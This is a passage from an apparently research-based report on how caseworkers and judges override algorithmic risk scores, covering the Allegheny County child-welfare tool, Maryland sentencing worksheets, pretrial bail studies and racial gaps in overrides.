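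- Among reports with understated scores that merited a flag, those that had lost the flag were investigated somewhat less often than those that kept it (58 percent compared with 63, from the same base). They were no less likely to need services. Either the flag or the extra work of overriding it seems to have made some difference.
- Screeners investigated reports with mistaken flags less often than reports with flags in general, but more often than unflagged reports with similar assessed scores. The 2020 study emphasizes the first comparison and the reanalysis the second. If both are real, the flag moved decisions part of the way.

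Among reports that merited a flag, the rate of investigation stayed about the same however far the shown score fell below the correct one. This is evidence against the idea that the shown score influenced screeners, because a score that is 12 points too low should reduce investigations more than one that is 2 points too low. The score could still have had an influence if the families' extra risk increased along with the error. That is possible, because a longer history leaves more for the fault to erase, but the two effects would have had to cancel out quite closely.

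Running the faulty software on reports from before August 2016 would make it easier to separate the score's influence on screeners from the effect of the families' extra risk. Screeners decided those reports without a score, so any difference in how they treated families the fault would have affected would reflect extra risk alone. Subtracting that difference from the later one would leave the score's influence. No one has managed to reproduce the fault, but the models that predict its size could identify earlier reports it would probably have affected, which would allow a rough version of the same comparison.

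### Missing facts and bad predictions

The fault was also unusually easy for screeners to correct, because the score left out facts in the county's own files, which screeners could access and were trained to read. Many had screened reports for years before the score was introduced. In a later paper, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova examine whether the more experienced screeners compensated better.

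Most mistakes in risk scores are harder to catch. Suppose the lookups work and a father's old drug conviction raises the family's score to 17, although he has been sober for ten years and the children are doing well. Every input is correct, so nothing in the file contradicts the score. The screener would have to judge that the model gives the conviction too much weight for this family, and the fault provides no evidence about how well screeners do that.

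This may be why the screeners did better than Green and Chen's participants, who saw little beyond the facts the model had used. People may be better at correcting a score when they have relevant information the model didn't use.

Showing screeners the inputs might have exposed the fault within days, since anyone who knew the family would have noticed a zero next to "earlier investigations". It might also have made matters worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the files, which held the correct record. An agency that wants to display the inputs could reduce this risk by having screeners read the file first, or by checking a sample of the displayed facts against the records every week. The weekly check would have caught the Allegheny fault without relying on screeners.

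### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Errors unrelated to the seriousness of the case give a cleaner test of whether decisions shift toward a wrong number. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found errors of roughly this kind in Maryland's circuit courts. The state's guidelines recommend a sentence, but judges do not have to follow it. A court professional records the facts of the case on a worksheet, and those facts should determine the recommendation. In some cases the recommendation did not match the facts, apparently because of a mistake.

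For example, a correctly completed worksheet for a robbery might recommend five to ten years, while one with an error recommends three to seven. If such errors are unrelated to the robbery and to the judge's own views, a shorter average sentence in those cases shows the effect of the wrong recommendation. In Allegheny County, by contrast, whether the fault changed the score depended partly on the family's history.

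However, people who completed more worksheets made fewer errors, and errors were rarer for common types of offense. A fair comparison therefore needs similar offenses, because an unusual crime is more likely to have both a faulty worksheet and an unusual sentence.

Bushway and colleagues found that the recommendations influenced judges in cases of violent and drug crime, even though following them was voluntary. For violent offenses, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly too low but tended to discount those that were mistakenly too high. For drug and property offenses, which are simpler and more common, judges did not treat the two kinds of error differently.

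A wrong number can influence the decisions of experienced professionals in real cases, as the laboratory experiments predict. However, simple anchoring does not explain the uneven response to errors in violent cases, since a number that is too high should affect decisions about as much as one that is too low. Judges may have noticed the high errors more often because an excessive sentence seemed wrong to them and a lenient one did not. They may also have thought the guidelines too severe for some violent crimes and welcomed a recommendation that let them give a lighter sentence. That would resemble what Albright found in Kentucky, where a recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame for leniency they already favored.

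Maryland's number is also a recommended sentence rather than an estimate of risk, so a judge who followed a mistaken one may have been respecting the guidelines. An AFST score of 11 comes with no recommended action, so the mandatory flag is closer to the Maryland recommendation. The clearest signs of automation bias in the Allegheny data also involve the flag. The two studies suggest that officials are more likely to follow a mistaken instruction than a mistaken estimate, though 41 wrongly flagged reports are a small sample.

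Officials in the two places also tended to err in opposite directions. Allegheny screeners resisted scores that were too low and may have given in to some that were too high, so the fault's main harm was probably a few unnecessary investigations. In violent cases, Maryland judges accepted errors on the low side and resisted those on the high side, so the effect was mostly shorter sentences than correctly applied guidelines would have recommended. An agency can't assume its staff will catch the more harmful kind of mistake.

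Worksheet errors in Maryland appear to have had little effect on time served, because parole boards offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence. A prisoner whose sentence was too long because of an error might still have been released at about the usual time.

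## Judging overrides by what happened afterwards

In Allegheny County, researchers could identify wrong scores because a computing fault had miscalculated them. Most overrides involve correctly calculated scores, and the obvious way to judge those overrides is by what the person did next. If a judge releases a defendant against the recommendation and he comes to court, her decision seems to have been right. But if she jails a defendant despite a recommendation to release him, researchers can't observe whether he would have come to court.

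### The missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines whose outcome (the "label") they can see. It can make bad overrides look good. Suppose a judge hears 300 cases, and the recommendation based on the score is to release 200 people and detain 100. She also releases 200 people, but not exactly the same 200.

| Score recommends | Judge's decision | People | Known to have failed |
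|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 160 | 24 |
| Release | Detain (override) | 40 | None, as they were in jail |
| Detain | Release (override) | 40 | 6 |
| Detain | Detain | 60 | None, as they were in jail |

The court's records show failures in 6 of the judge's 80 overrides (7.5 percent) and in 24 of the 220 cases where she followed the score (11 percent). Half of the people in the override cases were in jail and could not fail, so the lower rate does not show that those decisions were safer.

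Judging her overrides fairly means comparing her decisions with what would have happened if she had always followed the score. The same 160 people would have gone free, with the same 24 failures. The 40 she detained despite low scores would also have gone free, and the 40 she released despite high scores would have stayed in jail, which would have prevented their 6 failures. We can't tell from her own cases how many of the 40 people she detained would have failed if released. If 10 would have, her overrides prevented 4 failures on balance. If only 2 would have, her overrides added 4 failures and sent 38 people to jail needlessly.

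A colleague's cases might show how many of the people a judge detained would have failed if released. Suppose the score recommended releasing 200 of the judge's defendants, and she detained 40 of them and released the other 160, of whom 24 failed. A colleague releases everyone the score recommends releasing, and 13 percent of them fail. If cases are assigned to the two judges at random, about 13 percent of the first judge's 200, or 26 people, should fail if all are released. Since 24 of the people she released failed, about 2 of the 40 she detained would have failed.

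Without such a colleague, researchers have to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one approach, which treats people whom several officials would all reject as if they would have failed. This approach is poorly suited to testing officials' judgment because it assumes they are right when they agree.

Hotlines have a similar problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats outcomes at a child-maltreatment hotline as visible only when a screener sends the report for investigation. In Allegheny County, for example, the service decisions used as a check exist only for families the county investigated.

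### The New York claim

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform bail judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases and asked what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. The model predicted only whether defendants would miss court dates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* explains that this was the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

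One of their comparisons largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes. The researchers start with the people whom lenient judges released and simulate jailing more of them, from highest predicted risk down, until as many are in jail as under a stricter judge. Because all of these people were actually released, the researchers know how each behaved and can count the failures that jail would have prevented. By this measure, stricter judges could have prevented as many failures as they did while jailing about half as many additional people.

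The researchers could calculate only a range for a rule that reconsidered every case, including those of people whom all the judges might have jailed. With the same number of people in jail, the model would have reduced failures by 14.4 to 24.7 percent. The lower figure assumes that everyone the judges jailed would have failed.

This was a simulation, so it can't show what judges do when they see a score. It also describes judges as a group. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same records, from November 2008 to November 2013, to examine how many individual judges were demonstrably making mistakes. A decision that looks wrong in the data may have a good reason behind it, because a judge may know things that the records omit and may consider jail worse for some people than for others.

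Their test looks for decisions that no such reason could explain. Suppose a judge releases some defendants over 25, and 35 percent of them miss court. She detains others over 25, of whom at most 20 percent would have missed court, based on lenient judges' results. By swapping the two groups, she could have had fewer missed court dates without jailing more people. That holds however she weighs a missed date against a needless detention, provided she weighs them the same way for everyone over 25.

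At least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges failed the test. Those who failed typically distinguished too little between people at low and high risk. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test can't detect, but the result doesn't show that algorithms beat judges in general. Rambachan and Ludwig found that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the judges who failed, under a range of views about how bad detention is. They also warn that New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the findings may not describe its judges today.

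### Judges who had a score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who did see a score and could override it. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the journal version keeps its main result.

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The tool recommended detention for the about 16 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 6 and release for everyone else. Judges usually decided from the report, before the hearing began.

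| Recommendation | What happened | People | Missed court or had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detained | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Detain | Released | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |

Decisions departed from the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. The rate was 12 percent when the tool recommended release and 54 percent when it recommended detention.

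The court ran day and night and judges took turns covering it, so which judge a defendant got was nearly random among people arrested in the same period. Angelova and colleagues checked that different judges got defendants with similar records, then used the judges' differences in leniency to estimate the missing outcomes.

The researchers began with a single cut-off and looked at the people whom the tool recommended for release. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the failure rate among those released against the share of the group that the judge released. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the failure rate if a judge released everyone in the group. The estimate was 13.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 12 to 15. Many judges already released nearly everyone in this group, so the line did not have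 to extend far.

They then repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to compare each judge with a version of the tool that released the same share of people. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent, so without this step, a judge who released 95 percent might look bad at predicting risk when she was only more lenient than the tool.

Finally, the researchers compared each judge's failure rate with the tool's. Some judges had heard only about a hundred cases and could look good or bad by luck, so they adjusted the results for chance.

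### Nine judges in ten did worse than the score

About 90 percent of judges (interval about 78 to 100) had a higher failure rate than the tool would have had at the same release rate, and the other 10 percent had a lower one. On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 3.4), or about 15 percent.

The table roughly shows where the gap comes from. If judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released 84.5 percent of people, and about 13.8 percent of those would have failed. They released 83 percent, and 15.9 percent of those failed. They jailed thousands of people with lower scores while releasing thousands with the highest score, who failed twice as often as others.

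In Dane County, the PSA alone would have made more errors than the commissioner did, but that comparison did not hold the release rate fixed.

A more sophisticated model, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, would have reduced the failure rate by another 0.4 points and outperformed 95 percent of judges. Most of the tool's advantage therefore came from applying a simple points system consistently, not from advanced methods.

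### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for people with similar records. Both groups also responded to the recommendation itself. At the cut-off between release and detention, the release rate dropped by 16 percentage points for the better judges and 13 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

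The two groups of judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool leaves out. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have done better by applying their usual rules to the tool's facts and ignoring everything else.

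Some of those other facts appear in the reports. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or who had a risk factor that a pretrial officer had noted, both of which predicted failure.

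The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic cases. Some cases involved a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while free before trial, usually after a different judge had released them. In the four shifts after hearing such a case, the weaker judges released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often. The better judges' release rate did not change, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Across all judges, the extra caution soon wore off and did not detectably reduce the failure rate.

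In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances when deciding on bail. They also ordered treatment and supervision more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Their better results may therefore not be due only to better prediction. If supervision gets people to court, a judge who orders it will have fewer failures even if she is no better at recognizing who is risky.

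The better judges are hard to identify in advance. Experience, politics and legal training did not distinguish them. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but this was the only one of seven personal traits to reach statistical significance, and it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the other six.

The "high-skill" group is also broader than its label suggests. It includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so a judge with an 85 percent chance of doing worse would qualify. Still, luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. Those who did well in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half too.

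### Did the judges want something else?

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because he is the only carer for his children may still have judged the risk correctly. Judges in Virginia also weighed something other than risk when they gave young people lenient sentences. Angelova and colleagues reply that bail law in the city they studied is narrower than sentencing law, because judges may consider only the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime.

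Judges may have other aims regardless of what the law allows, so the researchers also looked for signs of them. When they counted only violent arrests, in case judges cared mostly about violence and little about missed court dates, 94 percent of judges did worse than the tool. The figure was 91 percent when they weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society. They also compared results within groups defined by age, race, education and charge, since judges might be lenient toward the young or people with minor charges. In each group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

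These checks work only for aims connected to something in the records. If a judge releases some defendants because they are carers, and the court doesn't record who is a carer, her decisions will look like poor prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig's test has the same weakness, and they give the example of family circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to jail him.

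Bail judges also seem to respond to pressures unrelated to any defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. The rate of failures hardly changed. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain months before an election and follows a similar one just before it may therefore have the same view of that kind of defendant both times.

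### Is a new arrest a fair test?

About three-quarters of the released people counted as failures had a new arrest but no missed court date. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than others, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behavior.

Judging overrides by later arrests could favor the tool, because its designers used arrests to build it. Suppose a judge knows that officers in one district arrest people for trivial offenses, so she discounts a defendant's record. She may be right about how dangerous he is, but if the same officers arrest him again, her override will count as a mistake in the study.

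This problem affects missed court dates less. When only missed court dates counted, 76 percent of judges did worse than the tool, compared with 89 percent when only new arrests counted, so the conclusion still holds, but less strongly.

### Who really made the override?

The study counts people as detained if they could not pay their bail, and as released if they could. In 82 percent of cases where someone went free against a recommendation to detain, the judge had set money bail and the person had paid it. Some of these judges may have wanted the person to stay in jail but set the bail too low.

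Angelova and colleagues treat a low bail as a decision to release and a high one as a decision to detain. They also suggest that the weaker judges' use of money bail may have led to mistaken releases and detentions. But misjudging a defendant's savings is a different mistake from misjudging whether he will come to court. Much of the gap between the judges and the tool comes from people with high risk scores who went free, so part of it may come from money bail rather than poor predictions, and training judges to assess risk would not fix that part.

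### How much depends on the line?

Without comparing lenient and strict judges, researchers can learn almost nothing from the data about how many judges did worse than the tool. The share could be anywhere from zero, if everyone in jail would have misbehaved after release, to 98 percent, if everyone would have behaved well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When judges act on information that isn't in the records, researchers can calculate only a range of possible results unless they make further assumptions.

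The main finding does not depend heavily on the shape of the line. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only to the most lenient judge's actual release rate and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

The study's most striking claim is that many judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This claim is less secure because the share of such judges varies widely with the analysis. The main estimate was 69 percent, but it rose to 92 percent with a curved line, and fell to 41 percent without an adjustment for when each shift took place and to 20 percent when only missed court dates counted.

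The claim depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would fail if judges released everyone. The published figures allow a rough check. The estimate implies about 5,565 failures among all 37,855 defendants. About 4,985 of the 31,350 people released did fail, which leaves only 580 failures among the 6,505 people in jail, a rate of 9 percent. But 2,721 of the people in jail had the highest new-arrest score. If they had failed as often as released people with that score, they alone would have added about 790 failures, more than the estimate implies for everyone in jail.

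So either the judges jailed by far the safest of the high-scoring people and released the riskiest, or the estimate is too low. The estimate's interval extends up to about 16.7 percent. If that were the true figure, about 20 percent of the people in jail would have failed if released, and the judges as a whole would have done slightly better than chance.

The same estimate is the basis for the paper's suggestion that the city could lower its failure rate by releasing everyone. Even if that is correct, the rate is a share of the people released, and the number of failures would still rise because more people would be released.

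### What one outcome can show

Suppose a judge releases a man with the highest risk score, and he comes to every hearing and stays out of trouble. We learn little about her judgment from this, because about 71 percent of such people in this city did the same.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the judge was as likely to have had a sound reason as to have been careless, and that the man's true risk of failure was 10 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. If he succeeds, the chance that she had a sound reason rises only from 50 to 56 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). If he fails, it falls to 25 percent (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3)). The reviewer learns more from a failure than from a success, but a sound decision can still end in failure.

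If a judge detains a defendant despite a recommendation to release him, no one can observe what he would have done if released. Other judges' cases could show how often similar defendants miss court or are rearrested after release, but not whether he would have.

Adding up one judge's overrides gives only a rough measure of how well that judge decides. The judges in this study averaged about 51 releases each against a recommendation to detain. With a true failure rate of 29 percent, chance alone could easily move a judge's observed rate 12 points in either direction, so a court that ranked its judges this way would reward and punish some of them for luck. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges, even with more than three years of data.

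Outcomes are more useful for testing the reasons behind overrides than for judging individual overrides. If a judge jails a woman because she has no telephone, nobody can find out whether she would have come to court. But researchers can use thousands of other cases to check whether people without telephones miss court more often, and in this city not having a telephone did little to predict missed court dates.

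## Checking whose cases are overridden

A court's overall override rate doesn't show in whose cases judges override the score. A judge who jails people because they have no telephone, for example, will override release recommendations more often for poor defendants than for well-off ones. Or suppose a score recommends release for 800 white and 200 Black defendants. Judges release 680 of the white defendants (85 percent) and 120 of the Black defendants (60 percent). They followed the recommendation 80 percent of the time overall, but a court that reports only that figure omits the 25-point gap between the two groups.

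Separate agreement rates for each group can also be misleading. Judges might agree with the score in 80 percent of cases for both Black and white defendants, but mostly override it to release white defendants and to jail Black ones. An agency has to count lenient and harsh overrides separately, and compare people with the same score.

### Where a gap can come from

A hotline may investigate Black families more often than white ones for several reasons. Black families may have higher scores, in which case screeners who followed the score exactly would still investigate them more often. Screeners may treat Black and white families with the same score differently. Or the groups may differ in something outside the score, such as what callers allege, how many children live in the home or which official handles the report.

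Suppose half of the reports about Black families have high scores, compared with 30 percent of those about white families. Investigating every report with a high score and no others would produce a gap of 20 percentage points in investigation rates. Real screeners follow the score more loosely. They investigate 60 percent of white families with high scores and 35 percent of those with low scores. The table shows the results if they treat Black families the same way, and if they investigate Black families 5 percentage points more often at both score levels.

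| Who decides | White families investigated | Black families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Screeners, same treatment at each score | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
| Screeners, 5 points more for Black families | 42.5% | 52.5% | 10 points |

In the last row, the screeners' gap is half as large as the score's, even though they investigate Black families more often at every score. A researcher could correctly report both that these screeners narrowed the algorithm's racial gap and that they treated similar families unequally.

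Something outside the score could also explain the extra 5 points. If callers allege drug abuse more often in one group, researchers can compare only reports with similar allegations. But a gap that disappears after such an adjustment isn't necessarily fair. Adjusting for whether defendants have a telephone would shrink the gap between rich and poor defendants, even though lacking a telephone isn't a good reason to jail someone.

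### Kentucky's lenient default

Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk, but judges often overrode it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) examines whose cases they overrode. It uses 383,080 bail decisions by 563 judges from July 2009 to June 2013, before and after the law took effect. All the defendants were men, about 79 percent of them white and 21 percent Black.

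The racial gap in release without money bail widened after the law. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk rating. Differences in the two groups' mix of ratings did not explain the wider gap.

To find out why, Albright measured the change in the gap three ways for each rating. She started with the raw difference, then adjusted for the charge, the criminal record and other facts the judge had. Finally, she compared only defendants who came before the same judge in the same month. If the gap shrinks at the last step, it came from differences between judges rather than from any judge treating the two groups differently.

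The facts of the case explained little of the change for either risk rating. For low-risk defendants, most of the change disappeared when they were compared with others seen by the same judge in the same month. Judges in counties with a larger white population responded more strongly to the new default, so more of its benefit went to white defendants.

A difference like that can create a large racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and another has 500 of each. Before the law, judges in both counties release 20 percent of each group without money bail. Afterward, the first county's judges raise that to 60 percent for both groups, and the second county's judges change nothing. Across the two counties, judges now release 46 percent of the white defendants and 27 percent of the Black defendants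 without money bail.

Stevenson, who studied the same law, found no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention once she accounted for differences in regional trends.

Among moderate-risk defendants, however, the gap remained when Albright compared people before the same judge in the same month, and it had not existed before the law. One possible reason is that judges heard only the label and may have assumed, consciously or not, that a Black defendant was nearer the top of the moderate range. Albright connects this to a theoretical argument that simple risk tools give decision-makers a reason to take group membership into account. She calls her evidence for it suggestive.

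Later work by Albright found the same pattern among defendants with identical scores, so the gap doesn't exist simply because Black defendants have higher scores within the same label. Judges' guesses about those scores could still cause it.

These two gaps call for different remedies. Telling judges the exact score might help with moderate-risk defendants but would do little for low-risk defendants in a county whose judges ignore the default. Albright suggests two reasons why those judges might have responded less. Larger counties in Kentucky tend to have a larger Black population and may attract more experienced judges, who may pay less attention to a new policy. Alternatively, judges may have been warier of releasing defendants if they had seen more of those they released miss court or get arrested.

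### Allegheny before and after the score

In their 2022 reanalysis of the AFST, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared investigation rates by race and neighborhood. They counted a report as involving Black children if at least one child on it was Black, and a neighborhood as poor if at least 20 percent of its households were below the poverty line.

| Reports | Before the tool | With the tool | Score alone |
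|---|---|---|---|
| Involving Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| **Racial gap** | **9 points** | **9 points** | **15 points** |
| Poor neighborhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighborhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| **Neighborhood gap** | **5 points** | **1 point** | **11 points** |

The last column simulates investigating the reports with the highest scores until the share investigated matches the screeners' share. The simulation uses the scores shown on the screen, many of which were wrong because of the computing fault, so correct scores might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

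The racial gap stayed at 9 points when screeners began using the tool and would have grown to 15 if decisions had followed the score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners produced a smaller gap than the algorithm would have because they considered things other than the score. They found no sign that screeners responded differently to the score depending on the child's race.

In the regression, screeners were still more likely to investigate a report involving Black children than another report with the same score. The coefficient of 0.426 raises a 50 percent chance of investigation to about 60 percent (interval 55 to 65), after adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't count this as unequal overriding, because the difference existed before the tool and did not detectably change. But an agency that measured how often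 screeners investigated low-scoring families would find a higher rate for Black families.

It is also uncertain whether the difference stayed the same. The estimated overall change is close to zero, but its interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 10, again starting from a 50 percent chance.

The raw gap between poor and other neighborhoods fell from 5 points to 1, but the regression detected no effect of the tool on this gap, so some of the fall may reflect a changing mix of allegations or screeners. In both periods, the assessed score seems to have mattered somewhat more in poor neighborhoods. Families there were less likely than others to be investigated when their scores were low, and more likely when their scores were high.

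Differences between screeners don't appear to have created a racial gap the way differences between Kentucky judges did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior screeners investigated far more often than newer ones, even at the same score, and that newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. It found no evidence that the relationship between experience and decisions varied with the child's race.

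### Did workers correct the tool, or the tool correct the workers?

Two later studies of the AFST seem to contradict each other. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that screeners reduced the algorithm's racial gap. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that using the algorithm reduced the racial gap in screeners' decisions.

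Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions and interviewed screeners about how they used the score. Like De-Arteaga and colleagues, they compared the screeners' decisions with those that the score alone would have produced. The gap between Black and white children was 9 points in the screeners' decisions and would have been 20 points under the score alone.

The interviews suggest how screeners did this. A summary of the paper by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a screener who looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The screener thought a prison stay ten years ago had nothing to do with the family's situation now. If Black parents more often have such old records, ignoring those records narrows the gap, whether or not the screener is thinking about race.

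Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after August 2016. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. About half involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Because both groups' reports went through the new tool, they could not estimate the tool's effect on each group separately, only whether it changed decisions for one group more than for the other.

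Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 points more often than those involving white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller (interval 1.9 to 4.8). After the researchers adjusted for the allegation, the children's ages, who made the report and the score the tool's third version would have given, the original gap was 6.4 points and it shrank by 3.1.

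The table puts the comparisons side by side.

| Study | Compared with | Gap in that comparison | Gap when screeners used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The score alone | 20 points | 9 points |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The score alone | 15 points | 9 points |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Screeners before the tool | 9 points | 9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |

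The first two rows are consistent with the last. Screeners using the tool can have a smaller gap than the score alone would produce, and also a smaller gap than screeners had before the tool. A county deciding whether to adopt a score needs the comparison with its earlier decisions. The comparison with the score alone matters more if managers want to make overrides harder.

The last two rows disagree slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues had 23,626 reports, so chance alone could have shifted their estimate of the change by about 2.5 points in either direction. Their comparison group also included children who were neither Black nor white, and their data ended in 2017. One term in their regression is slight evidence of a narrower gap among reports that merited a flag. Taken alone, it would lower a 77 percent chance of investigation to about 71 percent for Black children, but it could easily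 be due to chance.

### How the gap narrowed

Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the change among reports with the highest scores, 18 to 20. Before the tool, screeners investigated these reports 9.2 percentage points more often if they involved Black children, and that gap fell by 6.0 points. The tool mainly increased investigations of high-scoring families, apparently more for white families. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the racial gap narrowed among children with low scores.

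Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to the high-risk protocol, which screens reports in by default. That can't be the whole explanation, because the overall gap fell sharply in 2016, when the computing fault kept most of the flags off the screen. The overall gap later widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

Another county effort in 2016 to reduce disparities could have produced the same change, although Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of none. They could partly check this for removals from home, because the law requires screeners to investigate some reports whatever the score. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points more among reports that screeners could close than among those they had to investigate. This difference is about half of the earlier gap, but its interval runs from 3.5 points to roughly zero.

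To check whether screeners had narrowed the gap by closing reports about children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted closed reports that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports involving white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. The relative decline was about twice as large for white children, but both groups had about 3 fewer such cases per 1,000 reports. This is a simple comparison of two periods, so a change in how readily the county removed children could also explain the declines.

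Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that the county contracted them to build the AFST, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data analytics company. Their comparison with past decisions is sensible and their results could be right, but a team without ties to the tool should repeat the comparison.

### The case against the score, and the county's reply

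The removal figures may themselves reflect bias. Closed reports involving Black children were followed by a removal more than twice as often as those involving white children, both before and after the tool was introduced. Screeners may be missing more Black children who are in danger, or the agency may remove Black children more readily in similar circumstances. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny County has a similar bias, a score trained to predict removals will reproduce it, and a check based on removals won't detect it.

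Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, makes the best-known criticism of the AFST in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argues that the tool relies on records of public services, so it has far more data on families who use a public clinic or drug program than on families who pay for private ones. On this view, a high score partly measures how much contact a family has had with the government. The 11-point neighborhood gap under the score alone is what one would expect if she is right, but it doesn't prove her point, because there is also evidence that poverty itself increases maltreatment. Worries about racial effects led Oregon to stop using a similar algorithm and contributed to California's decision to abandon plans for one.

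County officials told the Associated Press in 2022 that screeners can always override the AFST, and they called the comparison with decisions based on the score alone hypothetical. Rittenhouse and colleagues raise the same objection, since the county never meant the tool to be used that way.

The reply accurately describes how the county uses the tool, but it makes the tool's fairness depend on screeners continuing to override it. The racial gap appears to have narrowed when screeners followed the score somewhat more closely, because they treated high-scoring families more alike. If they followed it completely, the gap would widen to 15 or 20 points, because Black families have higher scores. Nobody has measured how closely screeners could follow the score before the gap began to grow.

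## Finding out how officials use the score at work

Decision records can show that a screener closed a report with a score of 19, but not whether she had already decided to close it before she saw the score. To find out, researchers have interviewed officials, sat beside them as they worked and transcribed their meetings.

Interviews show what officials believe about a score, but are poor evidence of its influence because people may not know what changed their minds. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an Allegheny County screener who said that the AFST had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched the same screener switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough to require one.

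Judges may overstate how often they follow the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often decide in line with a pretrial tool's recommendation. In most of the bail courts with published records, judges did so about half the time or less. The survey and the records cover different courts, so they don't prove that anyone misreported. Only 63 percent of the judges surveyed said they always or often agree with the scores, so some apparently follow scores they don't agree with.

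Researchers who watch officials at work don't have to rely on the officials' memories, but a screener may behave differently when watched. These studies are also small, and most have no comparison group working without a score, so they are better at explaining how a score influences decisions than at measuring how much.

### What caseworkers said in 41 taped meetings

The most direct record of officials using a score comes from the randomized trial in Douglas County, Colorado. The county videotaped 52 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate reports, and Eiermann and colleagues analyzed verbatim transcripts of the 41 recordings that were saved properly. The meetings covered 207 reports, and which teams could see a score was decided at random. A team with a score was supposed to review and discuss the family's records and the new report before looking at the score. Teams spent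 an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

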